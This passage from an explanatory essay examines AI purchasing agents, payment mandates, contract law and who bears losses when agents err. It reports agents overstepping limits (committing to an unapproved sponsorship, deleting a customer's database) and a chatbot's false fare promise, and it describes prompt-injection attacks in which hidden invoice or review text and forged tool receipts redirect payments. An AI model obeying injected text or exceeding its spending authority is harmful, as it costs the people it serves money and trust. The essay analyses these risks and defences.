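The researchers generated 2,130 messages, of which 1,680 made at least one forbidden transfer possible. Common precautions missed many of these:

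- A check of the displayed details combined with a list of approved addresses accepted 265 of the 1,680.
- Simulating the payment before signing accepted 840, because a simulation tries only the intended payment.
- Comparing the message with the merchant's own bill, as x402 payment services do, accepted 690 of the 780 to which that check applied. The number fell to 120 when the bill came from the mandate instead.

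The researchers' checker, Closure, rejected all 1,680 and accepted the other 450. They deliberately made many of the messages faulty, so these figures do not measure how often real wallets sign dangerous ones. They wrote both the checker and the main set of attacks, although they added tests with a tool that generates its own combinations of operations.

The usual x402 message is safer than a permit because it fixes the payee, the amount and the expiry date. AP2's sample code for x402 uses the same type of message. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in these messages, which normally do not identify the order or restrict who may submit the payment. The study sampled 26,653 completed payments in USDC, a dollar stablecoin, on a blockchain run by Coinbase. In 98.7% of them, anyone who held the signed message could have submitted it.

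That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a thief who submitted the message could not redirect the money. But the missing order number could still let a fraudster order the same £900 grinder from the supplier and claim the café's payment as their own. The blockchain record would match either order, so the supplier would have to rely on its own records to tell them apart.

Each message already contains a number, usually random, that prevents anyone from using the message twice. Replacing that number with a hash of the order's terms would tie the payment to one order. Restricting who can submit the message is harder. If a payment service submits it for a merchant with an ordinary account, the money has to pass through a separate program on the blockchain. The wallet's standard display would then name that program as the payee instead of the merchant, which makes the request harder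 for the owner to check. Mandatelock, the researchers' version of this design, rejected all 10,800 altered mandates in their tests. Its network fees were 25% higher than those for a transfer that only the recipient could submit.

### Limits outside the model

Ordinary software outside the model can check each payment against spending limits and a list of permitted payees before any money moves. Unlike a mandate, this check does not require the supplier to adopt a new protocol.

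*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested this kind of check with attacks from a public competition. Between March and August 2026, contestants tried to talk a simulated bank's payment agent into breaking its rules, for a share of $6,500 in prizes. Uchibeke then replayed 4,371 of their attempts against 14 models from eight developers, with and without the check. The models included Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

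The competition had five levels. Levels 2 to 4 are the useful ones to compare because each allowed some payments and forbade others. Level 2 had three approved payees and a limit of $2,500 per payment. Levels 3 and 4 each had one approved payee and a lower limit, and Level 4 also required an audit code.

| Levels 2 to 4 | Model alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
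| Runs with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

The check refused only 187 of the 25,640 payment requests it examined, 148 of them because the recipient was not on the list.

Even without the check, only about 0.2% of runs led to a forbidden payment, and five of the 14 models made none. The 140 failures came from only 24 of the 790 sessions in which contestants had written the attacks, and one session produced 67 of them. The most successful trick was a forged receipt, a fake result from the bank's own payee-verification tool included in the attacker's message. It worked on seven models. It did not affect the check, because the check compared the real recipient with the list and ignored the conversation.

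Runs from the same session are related, so the 69,297 runs provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs would. Uchibeke instead treats the 790 sessions as independent trials. When there are no failures in *n* independent trials, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3/*n*, by a common rule. Here that is 3/790, or 0.38% of sessions.

Uchibeke founded the company that makes the check, but has released the results so that others can recalculate them. The version tested at Level 4 was stricter than the one the company published. The test also included no ordinary customers, so it cannot show how often the check would block a legitimate payment. The zero is not surprising, since code that correctly refuses everyone not on a list will not pay a stranger. Its value depends on whether the list is right and whether the agent can pay without going through the check.

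### A bad purchase within the limits

Level 4 also shows that such a check can allow payments prompted by an attack. Of its 1,293 attack messages, 809 led all 14 models to make a payment, in every case to the approved recipient. The policy allowed those payments, and the agent's instructions told it to process documented transfers to that recipient. But the messages came from people trying to break the system, and nobody established whether the payments had a genuine purpose.

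The café would have the same difficulty. Suppose the owner approves one supplier and a maximum that suits the purchase:

| What goes wrong | Would the limits stop it? |
|---|---|
| The agent agrees to £900 when the owner's ceiling is £700 | Yes |
| Hidden text in an invoice sends the payment to a thief's account | Yes, if the list ties the supplier to a particular account |
| An impostor takes the order in the supplier's name | Yes, if the software checks more than the name |
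| The supplier sells a reconditioned grinder as new | No |
| The agent buys a filter-coffee grinder for a café that sells espresso | Only if the owner has listed the acceptable models |

A limit doesn't ensure a fair price either. If the limit is £1,000 and the approved supplier charges £990 for a grinder that other shops sell for £600, the payment passes. A limit on each payment also allows repeated small losses unless there is a limit on the total. AP2 has a separate budget condition for mandates that an agent may use more than once, but somebody has to keep an accurate count of what the agent has spent.

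The owner could tighten the mandate by listing exact models, a price for each and one supplier. That would stop the agent from buying the filter-coffee grinder and make overcharging difficult. But the owner would have to do most of the shopping first. If the supplier then sent a reconditioned machine under the right product code, the mandates and receipts would still be in order.

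## Who is bound when two agents make a contract

A valid mandate shows which order the café's agent signed, but whether the café has to honour that order depends on contract law. A contract requires an agreement, and it is hard to see who agreed here, because no human on either side knew the terms when the two agents settled on £900.

Courts have long dealt with milder versions of this problem, because they judge agreement mainly by what each side appeared to accept. A person who signs a document without reading it is normally bound by it. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English case about an automatic car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner made an offer by setting up the entrance and that the driver accepted it by driving in. Nobody at the car park had decided to deal with that driver. But the owner had chosen the terms in advance, whereas two agents that negotiate in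 ordinary language can agree on a price and a warranty that neither principal considered.

### Laws that treat the agent as a tool

Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which every American state except New York has adopted, two "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An electronic agent is a program that acts without a person reviewing what it does. The drafters regarded it as a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. In their official comments, they anticipated that artificial intelligence might let programs act autonomously, and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

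Section 10, on errors, is much less useful when no human takes part. Someone who types 100 instead of 10 while ordering from a website can escape the order if the site gave them no chance to correct it. They must also report the error promptly, deal with the goods as the seller reasonably asks and not have benefited from them. But this rule protects only an individual who makes a mistake when dealing with the other side's program. If the café's agent orders 100 grinders from the supplier's agent, no individual has made that mistake. Another part of section 10 covers errors in transmission, but only if the parties had agreed on a security procedure to detect them. Other errors fall under the ordinary law of mistake.

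UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body that drafts model trade laws for countries to adopt, also treats automated systems as tools with no will of their own. Under Article 5 of its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024, a contract is not invalid "on the sole ground that no natural person reviewed or intervened". Article 7 covers attribution, which means legally treating an agent's act as someone else's. The parties can agree on a procedure for attribution. If they don't, the act is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was unexpected. That person can be a café that subscribes to an agent run by somebody else.

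Article 8, which countries can leave out, deals with unexpected actions. It prevents the supplier from relying on something the café's agent did if two conditions hold:

1. The café could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The supplier knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the café did not expect it.

The parties can agree to exclude this rule. It is optional because some people involved in the drafting thought existing law could handle unexpected actions and a special rule might interfere with it.

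No country appears to have adopted the model law so far. UNCITRAL's (2026) April overview of the countries that have adopted its model laws has no column for this one. In May 2026, the Parliament of Mauritius passed *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* (2026), which recognises contracts between automated systems but takes its terminology from a 2005 UN convention. The Act lets a person withdraw a typing error, much as UETA does, and has no rule on unexpected actions. It will take effect on a date that the government proclaims.

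The Commonwealth's 2025 Model Law on Digital Trade may lead member countries to adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* explains that it is meant to help them do so, and it covers automated contracting, according to the law journal CILJ. England has no equivalent statute, and in 2021 the Law Commission advised that existing contract law could handle contracts made by code.

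Businesses can also write their own rules. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for this purpose, but the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

### Actual and apparent authority

The law of agency already has detailed rules for people who make contracts on behalf of others. An agent agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. The agent's *actual authority* covers what the principal has told the agent to do and whatever the agent reasonably understands that to include. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose boss wants an urgent document delivered 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for a courier when the post would have cost $75.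 The assistant probably had authority to spend the extra money, because the boss set a deadline but no budget.

*Apparent authority* protects outsiders. If the café gives an employee the title of purchasing manager, a supplier can reasonably assume that the employee may buy a grinder. The café is then bound by a £900 order even if it had privately set the employee a £700 limit. The supplier's belief has to come from something the café said or did, so a stranger who merely claims to be the purchasing manager cannot bind the café.

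Software is not an agent in this sense, because it cannot agree to act for anyone. A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the supplier, and one who conceals whom they act for can become a party to the contract. An AI agent has no money and cannot be a party to a contract, so if the café disowns the order, the supplier cannot sue the agent instead.

Apparent authority is also difficult to apply when the supplier uses software, because it depends on what the supplier believed, and nobody there believed anything about the café's agent. A court could look for that belief in how the supplier designed its system, as the judge in the Danish tax case did with reliance. UNCITRAL's attribution rule avoids the problem because it does not depend on the supplier's beliefs.

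In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) argues that agency law is still a good guide to what can go wrong. An AI agent, like a human one, may have information its principal lacks, exceed its authority or act disloyally. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that act very fast and make decisions people cannot interpret. He therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure.

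Desai and Riedl agree that penalties designed for people will not discipline software, but they think online commerce already has better safeguards. In their example, a historian asks an agent to buy references on an obscure theory and sets no maximum price. Two sellers' pricing programs have pushed the price of a rare book up to $24 million. The agent tries to buy it, and the card company declines the payment because it exceeds the historian's credit limit.

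They also criticise Kolt for concentrating on harm to principals and neglecting the outsiders who deal with agents. This seems fair, but it also applies to their own example. A declined card protects the historian's money but doesn't settle whether the historian has bought the book. If the contract was made before the card was declined, the seller could in principle still sue for the price. A credit limit is also little help to a café, because an unwanted £900 purchase would look like any of its other purchases.

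### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

No court appears to have ruled yet on a contract between two agents built on language models. The closest major decision is *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), from Singapore's Court of Appeal, which concerned simpler programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. After an oversight by Quoine, the exchange's price-setting program malfunctioned. The exchange's software then wrongly flagged some customers who had borrowed to trade as short of funds, and bought ether with their bitcoin at the best price available.

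B2C2's offers were almost the only ones left. Its programmer had set the software to ask for about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the going rate, whenever it lacked enough market data. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which were worth about 12 bitcoin at the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the customers had made a mistake and that B2C2 knew it. Since no human had taken part in the trades, the judges looked at what the programmer knew from the writing of the program until the trades. They asked whether the programmer had realised that only someone who was mistaken would accept such a price, and had meant to take advantage of that. The majority found no such knowledge. They also held that the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades. Quoine therefore had no right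 to cancel the trades.

Lord Mance disagreed. He would have allowed the reversal because any reasonable trader who learned of those prices would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's approach suits a program that does exactly what its programmer wrote, and the judges stressed that B2C2's did. A language model has no comparable programmer, because the developer, the provider and the café's owner each shaped only part of what it does. If only the owner's knowledge counts, the café can almost always say that it knew nothing, and it has a reason to avoid finding out. Lord Mance's test would stop the café from relying on its ignorance, but it would make automated deals less certain, because a buyer might already have resold the goods by the time the seller made a claim.

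UNCITRAL considered a rule on this but left the matter to judges. One suggestion was to infer a person's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which they started using it, which resembles the majority's approach in *Quoine*.

Another possibility is to count what the agent itself recorded. The law normally treats a company as knowing whatever its human agents learn while doing their jobs. If the café's agent were an employee and wrote in its log that a price "looks like an error", the café would probably be treated as knowing of the error. Because the agent is a tool, that conclusion doesn't follow automatically. Section 15 of UETA partly addresses this by allowing a message to count as received even if no individual is aware of it. The café could not deny receiving a warning that the grinder was reconditioned just because only its agent had read it, but whether the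 café *knew* what the warning said is a separate question.

### A chatbot's false promise

*Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) concerned a false statement by a firm's own software. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could pay the full fare and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the airline's website correctly stated that the airline did not give the reduction after travel.

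Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. Desai and Riedl recount that it suggested the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected the argument and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 for the difference in fare. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

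The decision is useful against any firm that blames its software, but it does not bind other courts. It also rested on careless misrepresentation and did not treat the chatbot's promise as a term of the contract. Moffatt was a person who read the chatbot's answer and believed it. The café's agent, by contrast, could have read every page of the website in seconds, so a supplier might argue that it was unreasonable not to check. That argument would probably fail in England, where the Court of Appeal held in *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881) that a buyer does not lose a claim by passing up a chance to discover the truth.

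### The sales agent lied about the motor

Suppose the supplier's agent states that the grinder's 350-watt motor is 650 watts, and the café's agent orders the grinder for £900. The supplier and the café have a contract, and a court would very likely treat the statement as the supplier's own. If the café's agent ordered the grinder partly because of the statement, the café can usually cancel the contract, return the grinder and get its money back.

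This is so even if nobody told the agent to lie. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, the supplier also has to pay damages for an untrue statement unless it proves that it believed the statement, on reasonable grounds, when the contract was made. That is hard to prove when the supplier's own product sheet gives the correct figure and no employee ever believed the false one. If the statement was not fraudulent, though, the court can refuse cancellation and award damages instead.

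The main uncertainty is whether the figure influenced the café's agent, which is as hard to prove here as in a claim for deceit. If the order includes "650 watts" as a term of the contract, the café only has to show that the grinder does not match it. The café should still complain quickly, because a buyer who uses a machine for months may lose the right to return it.

### The purchasing agent overspent

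In the second case, the owner set a ceiling of £700 and the café's agent agreed to pay £900. If the supplier did not know about the ceiling, there is almost certainly a contract. A human purchasing manager would have bound the café through apparent authority, and UNCITRAL's attribution rule leads to the same result because the café was using the agent to buy equipment. Article 8 would not help the café either, because £900 is a normal price for the grinder and the supplier had no reason to suspect anything.

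The café therefore cannot cancel without the supplier's consent or a right to return the goods, though it may have a claim against its agent's provider. Even if a payment limit in a signed mandate stops the £900 from leaving the account, the café may still have agreed to buy the grinder, and the supplier could demand the price or compensation. The two businesses could avoid this by agreeing in advance that no order is binding until it comes with a valid mandate.

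The result could change if the supplier's software had received the £700 limit before accepting the order. A supplier who knows that a human agent is exceeding their authority cannot hold the principal to the deal. But it is again unclear whether the supplier counts as knowing something that only its software received.

### The purchasing agent was hijacked

Suppose a thief's hidden text makes the café's agent order three grinders from an honest supplier for £2,700, with delivery to a lock-up garage. English law treats two similar cases in opposite ways. If the thief had forged the owner's signature, there would be no contract with the café. If the thief had tricked an employee who was allowed to place orders, there would normally be a contract, because a buyer usually cannot cancel over a trick that the seller neither played nor knew about.

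A hijacked agent is like the tricked employee because the café chose it and gave it the power to buy. But the thief supplied the entire order, which makes the order look more like a forgery. The model law doesn't completely settle the question. To decide who was using a system, UNCITRAL would consider who deployed it, who controlled the action and who benefited. Here the café deployed the agent, but the thief controlled the order and stood to benefit from it.

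But UNCITRAL also explains that the rule on unexpected actions covers interference by third parties. That makes sense only if orders resulting from such interference usually count as the café's. The café would then have to show that the supplier should have known something was wrong. Three grinders for a small café and an unfamiliar address would be useful evidence, particularly if the supplier had sold to the café before.

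If the hidden text changed only the bank details on a genuine £900 order, the café is in a worse position. The contract is valid, and paying a thief does not normally settle the debt to the supplier. The café still owes the supplier £900 unless the supplier was responsible for the false details.

### The sales agent agreed to £9

The last case favours the café, at least at first. Its agent keeps pressing for a discount until the sales agent agrees to sell the £900 grinder for £9. In 2023, a customer similarly got a Californian car dealer's chatbot to "agree" to sell a new Chevrolet for $1, but nobody tested that deal in court. Some businesses accept the loss. Desai and Riedl mention an entrepreneur who honoured the wrong prices their software had quoted.

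The supplier's best argument is mistake. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller quoted hare skins by the pound when the trade normally priced them by the piece, which made them far too cheap. The judge held that the buyer must have realised the mistake and could not enforce the deal. If the café's owner saw the £9 price and told the agent to accept it quickly, the supplier should win for the same reason.

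The outcome is less clear if the owner knew nothing until the box arrived. Under the majority's approach in *Quoine*, the supplier would have to show that somebody had set up the café's agent to exploit such errors. Under Lord Mance's approach, the supplier would probably only have to show that any reasonable buyer would see at once that £9 was wrong.

Article 8 would help the supplier because it covers what the café could reasonably be expected to have known. But the supplier would also have to show that it could not reasonably have expected its agent to agree to £9. Chatbots have made such promises before, so this may be difficult for a business that let a language model haggle without setting a minimum price in ordinary code.

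Separately, the supplier could cancel the contract if the café's agent had got the price by lying, for example by claiming that the manager had approved a staff discount. The café would be responsible for its agent's false statement. A price of £600 that the agent won by stubborn haggling would almost certainly stand.

The supplier could avoid most of this through its terms of sale. Many online shops state that they accept an order only when they dispatch the goods. With such a term, the supplier could reject the £9 order if somebody noticed the price before dispatch.

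## Who bears the loss: principal, provider, developer or merchant

Suppose the café's agent orders the £900 grinder on a genuine supplier's website. A thief has posted a customer review there, with hidden text telling agents that payments now go to a different account. The agent obeys, and the thief empties the account and disappears. The café is £900 poorer and probably still owes the supplier £900. Nobody who can be found did anything dishonest, so one or more innocent parties will have to bear the loss. (Banks and card networks sometimes have to refund a payment, but assume that they don't here.)

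Wagman lists the candidates for bearing losses of this kind, from the user to the company that executed the payment, and writes that no rule decides among them. That is true of rules written for agents, but ordinary law by default leaves a loss where it fell, in this case on the café, unless there is a legal reason to move it.

### The case against each party

The argument for leaving the loss with the café is that it chose to use an agent, decided how much the agent could spend unsupervised, and keeps the benefits, such as the time saved. Whoever takes the benefits of an activity should, on this view, accept its ordinary risks, which include being tricked. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) similarly make users of the company's agents responsible for transactions made on their behalf and for "oversight appropriate to the task".

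But the café can't inspect or retrain the model. It is more like a customer who hires an independent contractor and leaves the methods to them. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, makes this comparison and argues that a user who sets only a broad goal should not automatically answer for how the agent pursues it. Kolt warns that such a rule would reward people for not controlling their agents. A café that never set up a list of permitted payees would be better off than one that did. A fairer rule would hold the café responsible only for neglecting the controls it had. Kolt cites a similar rule in American agency law for principals who are careless in choosing or supervising an agent.

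The argument against the agent's provider goes like this:

1. Only the provider can repair the agent's instructions, tools and payment checks.
2. It can learn from the failures of thousands of customers, while the café sees only its own.
3. It can spread the cost of rare thefts across all its subscriptions.
4. A company that pays for failures has a reason to prevent them.

So the provider should pay, but customers who never lose money have little reason to be careful, and a few will cheat. A café owner could post the hidden text, collect the £900 in a friend's account and claim another £900 from the provider. Insurers deal with the same problem by making customers bear the first part of any loss, perhaps £100, and refusing claims from those who ignored basic precautions. Similar rules would encourage honest cafés to take care, but the provider would still have to investigate suspicious claims.

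The developer could be sued because its model was arguably defective. A purchasing agent should not obey instructions in a stranger's review, but this one did. Manufacturers often have to pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. The developer can answer that it sold a general-purpose model whose weaknesses were well known, and that the provider chose to connect it to a bank account. Similarly, a steelmaker does not normally pay when an engineer uses ordinary steel in a bridge that needed something stronger.

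The American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether a safer design was feasible. Wang, Alam and colleagues found that injected text led to harm much more often in some models than in others, so the developer of one of the more vulnerable models would struggle to argue that a safer design wasn't feasible.

Finally, there is a case for holding the supplier responsible. It let the thief post a review on its page, it profits from the orders that agents place there, and nobody else could have removed the text before an agent read it. But the review was harmless to human visitors, and a small supplier can't test its pages on every model. If it had to pay for whatever agents misread, it might block agents or stop publishing reviews. Removing invisible text, however, requires no knowledge of models, because an honest reviewer has no reason to hide anything. It would be reasonable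 to hold the supplier responsible for hidden text but not for an ordinary sentence that happens to confuse an agent.

Current law gives suppliers some protection from liability for material that others post. A British website is generally not liable in damages for a user's unlawful material until the site knows about it, and American websites have broader protection under a law known as Section 230. A marketplace that hosts other firms' listings can often rely on the same rules.

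### Who could have prevented it most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. The aim is to minimize the combined cost of losses and of preventing them. The party that bears the loss then has a reason to take precautions, but only those that cost less than the losses they prevent.

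In an invented example, one provider's customers place 10,000 orders a year at £900 each, and hidden text diverts 20 of the payments to thieves. Only this provider uses the model.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Thefts that remain | Loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | 20 | £18,000 | £18,000 |
| Café owners phone to confirm the account, at £1.50 an order | £15,000 | 0 | £0 | £15,000 |
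| The provider's software checks the account | £7,000 | 2 | £1,800 | £8,800 |
| 50 suppliers filter their reviews, at £200 each | £10,000 | 8 | £7,200 | £17,200 |
| The developer retrains the model | £100,000 | 4 | £3,600 | £103,600 |

The provider should bear the loss, because its check results in the lowest total cost. If the cafés bore it, each owner would reasonably spend £1.50 on a phone call to avoid an average loss of £1.80. Together they would spend £15,000, which is £6,200 more than necessary.

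Now suppose a banking app lets owners confirm an account in seconds, for 20p an order. If the check catches every theft, the total falls to £2,000 and the café becomes the cheapest cost avoider, as it would with any check costing less than 88p an order. If busy owners tap "yes" without looking and miss half the thefts, the total is £11,000 and the loss should go back to the provider.

The cost per provider of retraining the developer's model depends on how many providers use it. If 100 providers of this size split the cost, each one's share is £1,000 and the total per provider is £4,600. That is cheaper than the provider's own check, but not as cheap as a 20p check that always works.

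Courts are unlikely to have figures this neat, and the principle doesn't account for whether the chosen party can pay. Kolt therefore also considers each party's resources to remedy the harm afterwards. A combination of precautions may also be better than any single one.

A fixed rule avoids some of these difficulties. Wagman, who suggests the cheapest-prevention test for agents, points to the card industry's switch to chips, when certain losses from counterfeit cards fell on whichever party had not adopted the technology. This gave that party a strong incentive to upgrade. A similar rule for agents could put the loss on a provider whose software does not check payees, or on a supplier that does not sign its bank details. But Wagman doubts that the companies now writing the payment protocols will agree on such a rule, because each would prefer that another party bear the loss.

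### Negligence when the cause runs through several agents

To win a negligence claim in England, the café must show that somebody owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused a foreseeable kind of loss. The duty is hard to show because the thief injured nobody and damaged no property, and English courts rarely award compensation in negligence for purely financial loss. The main exception, from *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), covers defendants who took on responsibility towards the claimant, as a professional adviser does. It is unlikely to apply to the developer, who has probably never heard of the café. Many American states also limit negligence claims for purely financial loss.

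The café has a better claim against its agent's provider, because English law normally adds a promise of reasonable care to a contract for services. Yao proposes a standard for judging that care. An agent should describe any irreversible, financially significant or legally important step and get confirmation before taking it. It should also disclose uncertainty, check regularly that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. A £900 payment to a new account would need confirmation. Users could knowingly relax this requirement and take on more of the blame, but they could not waive it for all steps at once.

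Yao applies these ideas to a loss that did not involve theft. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

Yao would have a court examine the particular step that did the damage and look in the agent's records for the answers to four questions:

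- Had a person set an overall goal?
- Do the recorded steps connect that goal to the harmful one?
- Was the harmful step within the agent's permissions?
- Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation?

The sponsorship was a way of getting to Davos, but Heyneman had not approved it. According to Yao, the developer or the company that deployed the agent may be liable if it set no spending cap and required no confirmation. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent unrestricted control over payments. If an agent drops the user's goal and pursues another, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, and compares the agent to an employee who leaves work to attend to private business.

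The four questions are useful, but the comparisons with human workers are less convincing. The victim of a careless contractor can sue the contractor, but nobody can sue software unless the law creates companies for agents. Excusing the user therefore means someone else must pay, and the comparison does not show who. A hijacked agent is also hard to classify. The café's agent was still following its instruction to buy the grinder, but a thief chose the payee.

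Causation becomes harder to prove when more than one agent is involved. Suppose the café's shopping agent read the review and passed the false account number to another provider's payment agent, and the payment agent sent the money. If either provider had checked the account, the café would still have its £900, so both failures to check caused the loss. An English court that found both providers liable could order either to pay the whole amount and let them divide it between themselves.

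But the café first has to prove what happened. If the shopping agent passed on only a summary and its provider kept no copy of the page, the café may be unable to show whether the false number came from the review, an email or the model's own mistake. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose records are missing or inadequate, which is fair when a provider failed to keep them. It helps the café less if both agents' records are complete and the payment agent's records show only that it obeyed a request from an agent it had permission to obey. Yao mostly considers one user and one agent, and acknowledges that chains of agents will complicate the evidence.

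Each provider could also blame the thief. A stranger's deliberate crime often ends the responsibility of people who were merely careless, but not if they had a duty to guard against that crime. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator went out and left a customer's house unlocked, and had to pay for the jewellery that a thief took. A provider that lets its agent pay any account it is given is in a similar position. It also could not easily argue that the theft was unforeseeable. English law requires only that the *kind* of harm was foreseeable, not the agent's exact path, which Yao notes nobody can predict, and prompt injection is a well-known danger.

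Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The statute does not specify how to divide the loss among the people and companies involved. The firm also describes *Mobley v Workday*, in which a federal court allowed job applicants to pursue discrimination claims against a company whose AI tools screened them for employers, because the company could be liable as the employers' "agent". The case suggests that a provider may be directly liable to people who are not its customers, although discrimination law differs a great deal from the law on financial losses.

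### Product liability and purely financial loss

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant does not have to prove that anyone was careless, and a court may presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The maker of a defective component can be liable as well as the maker of the finished product, so the developer of the model inside an agent could be liable too. Companies cannot exclude this liability by contract.

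None of this would recover the £900. The directive protects only people, not companies, and covers death, injury, damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes. According to its introductory text, purely financial loss does not trigger liability by itself, so even a private shopper whose agent paid a thief would have no claim. The shopper might have a claim if the agent deleted family photographs, or if a defect led it to order the wrong gas fitting and this caused a house fire.

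Britain is not bound by the directive. Its own Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not cover purely financial loss either, and it is doubtful whether the Act applies to software used over the internet.

A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have been more useful to a café in, say, Dublin. Proposed by the European Commission in 2022, it would have covered businesses as well as individuals, and any type of loss that national law already compensated. It would have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. For systems that the EU does not class as high-risk, which probably include most shopping agents, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered this causal link excessively difficult to prove. The claimant would still have had to show fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw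 the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

### Twelve months' fees

Because negligence and product liability offer so little help, much depends on contracts. Hua and colleagues report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms limited each company's liability to twelve months of fees, with exceptions. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* still had that limit in late November 2026, and applied it to negligence and strict product liability as far as the law allows. They also excluded liability for lost profits and the cost of buying substitute goods.

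OpenAI's May 2025 agreement made exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. A replacement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. An automated summary on the site indicates that the twelve-month limit remains.

Trial products come with less protection. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit liability for them to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less, and OpenAI accepted no liability for them in its May 2025 agreement.

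These agreements mostly concern the provider, which buys the model, and not the café. Suppose the provider pays the developer £60,000 a year, and one hidden message costs 500 of the provider's customers £900 each. The customers lose £450,000 in total, but the provider could recover at most £60,000 from the developer. If the provider's own terms also limit its liability to a year's fees and the café pays £20 a month, the café could recover at most £240 of its £900.

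A limit like this also weakens the provider's incentive to prevent thefts. In the invented example, the provider's £7,000 check would save customers £16,200 a year. But if the provider owes each victim only £240, it would pay £4,800 without the check and £7,480 with it, including compensation for the two remaining thefts. A provider that considered only its own costs would leave the check out.

English courts can strike down an unreasonable limit on liability in a company's standard terms. That may not help a British provider that buys its model from Anthropic, because under Anthropic's terms, contracts with British customers are governed by Irish law and disputes go to an arbitrator in Dublin. The café is not bound by the limit because it is not a party to that contract, but it would still need a legal claim against Anthropic.

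Some companies pay more than they have to. Hua and colleagues describe how Replit's chief executive publicly promised a refund after the company's coding agent deleted a customer's database in 2025. They point out that the refund depended on goodwill, and propose that providers put up deposits that are paid out when somebody proves a breach.

### When one provider runs both agents

The café and the supplier may use the same provider. Kolt raises the case of a company that operates both the agent selling a product and the agent negotiating to buy it, but leaves open how the company should handle it. This case is now plausible, since OpenAI's terms cover both personal agents called dots, which can buy things for users, and Business Agents, which companies configure inside ChatGPT. The terms do not specify whether the two bargain with each other.

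The argument for holding the provider liable for the stolen £900 is much stronger when the same company runs both agents. That company cannot blame another company's agent, and it can compare the account number in the hidden text with the one the supplier registered, probably at very little cost. Yet under the usual contract terms, the café and the supplier may each have accepted responsibility for their own agent. They could then end up fighting each other over the £900, while the provider owes each of them no more than a year's fees.

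The provider also has a conflict of interest. A human agent who acts for both buyer and seller normally needs the informed consent of both. Wagman notes that OpenAI took no cut of ChatGPT Wallet purchases at launch, but warns that a platform that earns money from merchants has a conflict its users cannot see. Wagman wants enforceable standards on whose interests an agent serves and how its provider discloses paid influence. Without them, a café that paid £50 too much would struggle to tell hard bargaining from favouritism, and the provider would hold both agents' records.

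A general duty to prevent losses could also conflict with confidentiality. If the supplier's agent overstates the motor's power, the provider may have the correct figure in the supplier's product sheet and could stop the sale. But it may also know that the café would pay up to £1,000 and that the supplier would accept £750, and neither customer would want it to use that information. A rule could require the provider to compare bank details and product specifications across the two accounts, but forbid it to share price limits or bargaining instructions between them.

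## Getting the money back: cards, bank transfers and stablecoins

A café that has lost £900 to a thief will usually call its bank before considering a lawsuit. Banks have to refund some stolen payments even when the bank did nothing wrong, and card networks have their own refund procedures. Both can be much quicker than going to court, but the outcome depends heavily on whether the money was sent by card, bank transfer or stablecoin.

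Payment law divides fraud into two groups. If a criminal copies a customer's card and buys things with it, the payment is unauthorised because the customer never agreed to it, and the bank normally has to refund it. If a criminal pretends to be the customer's solicitor and persuades them to send a house deposit to a new account, the customer did agree to the payment, though only because of a lie. This is called authorised push payment (APP) fraud. "Push" means that the payer sends the money instead of a shop collecting it.

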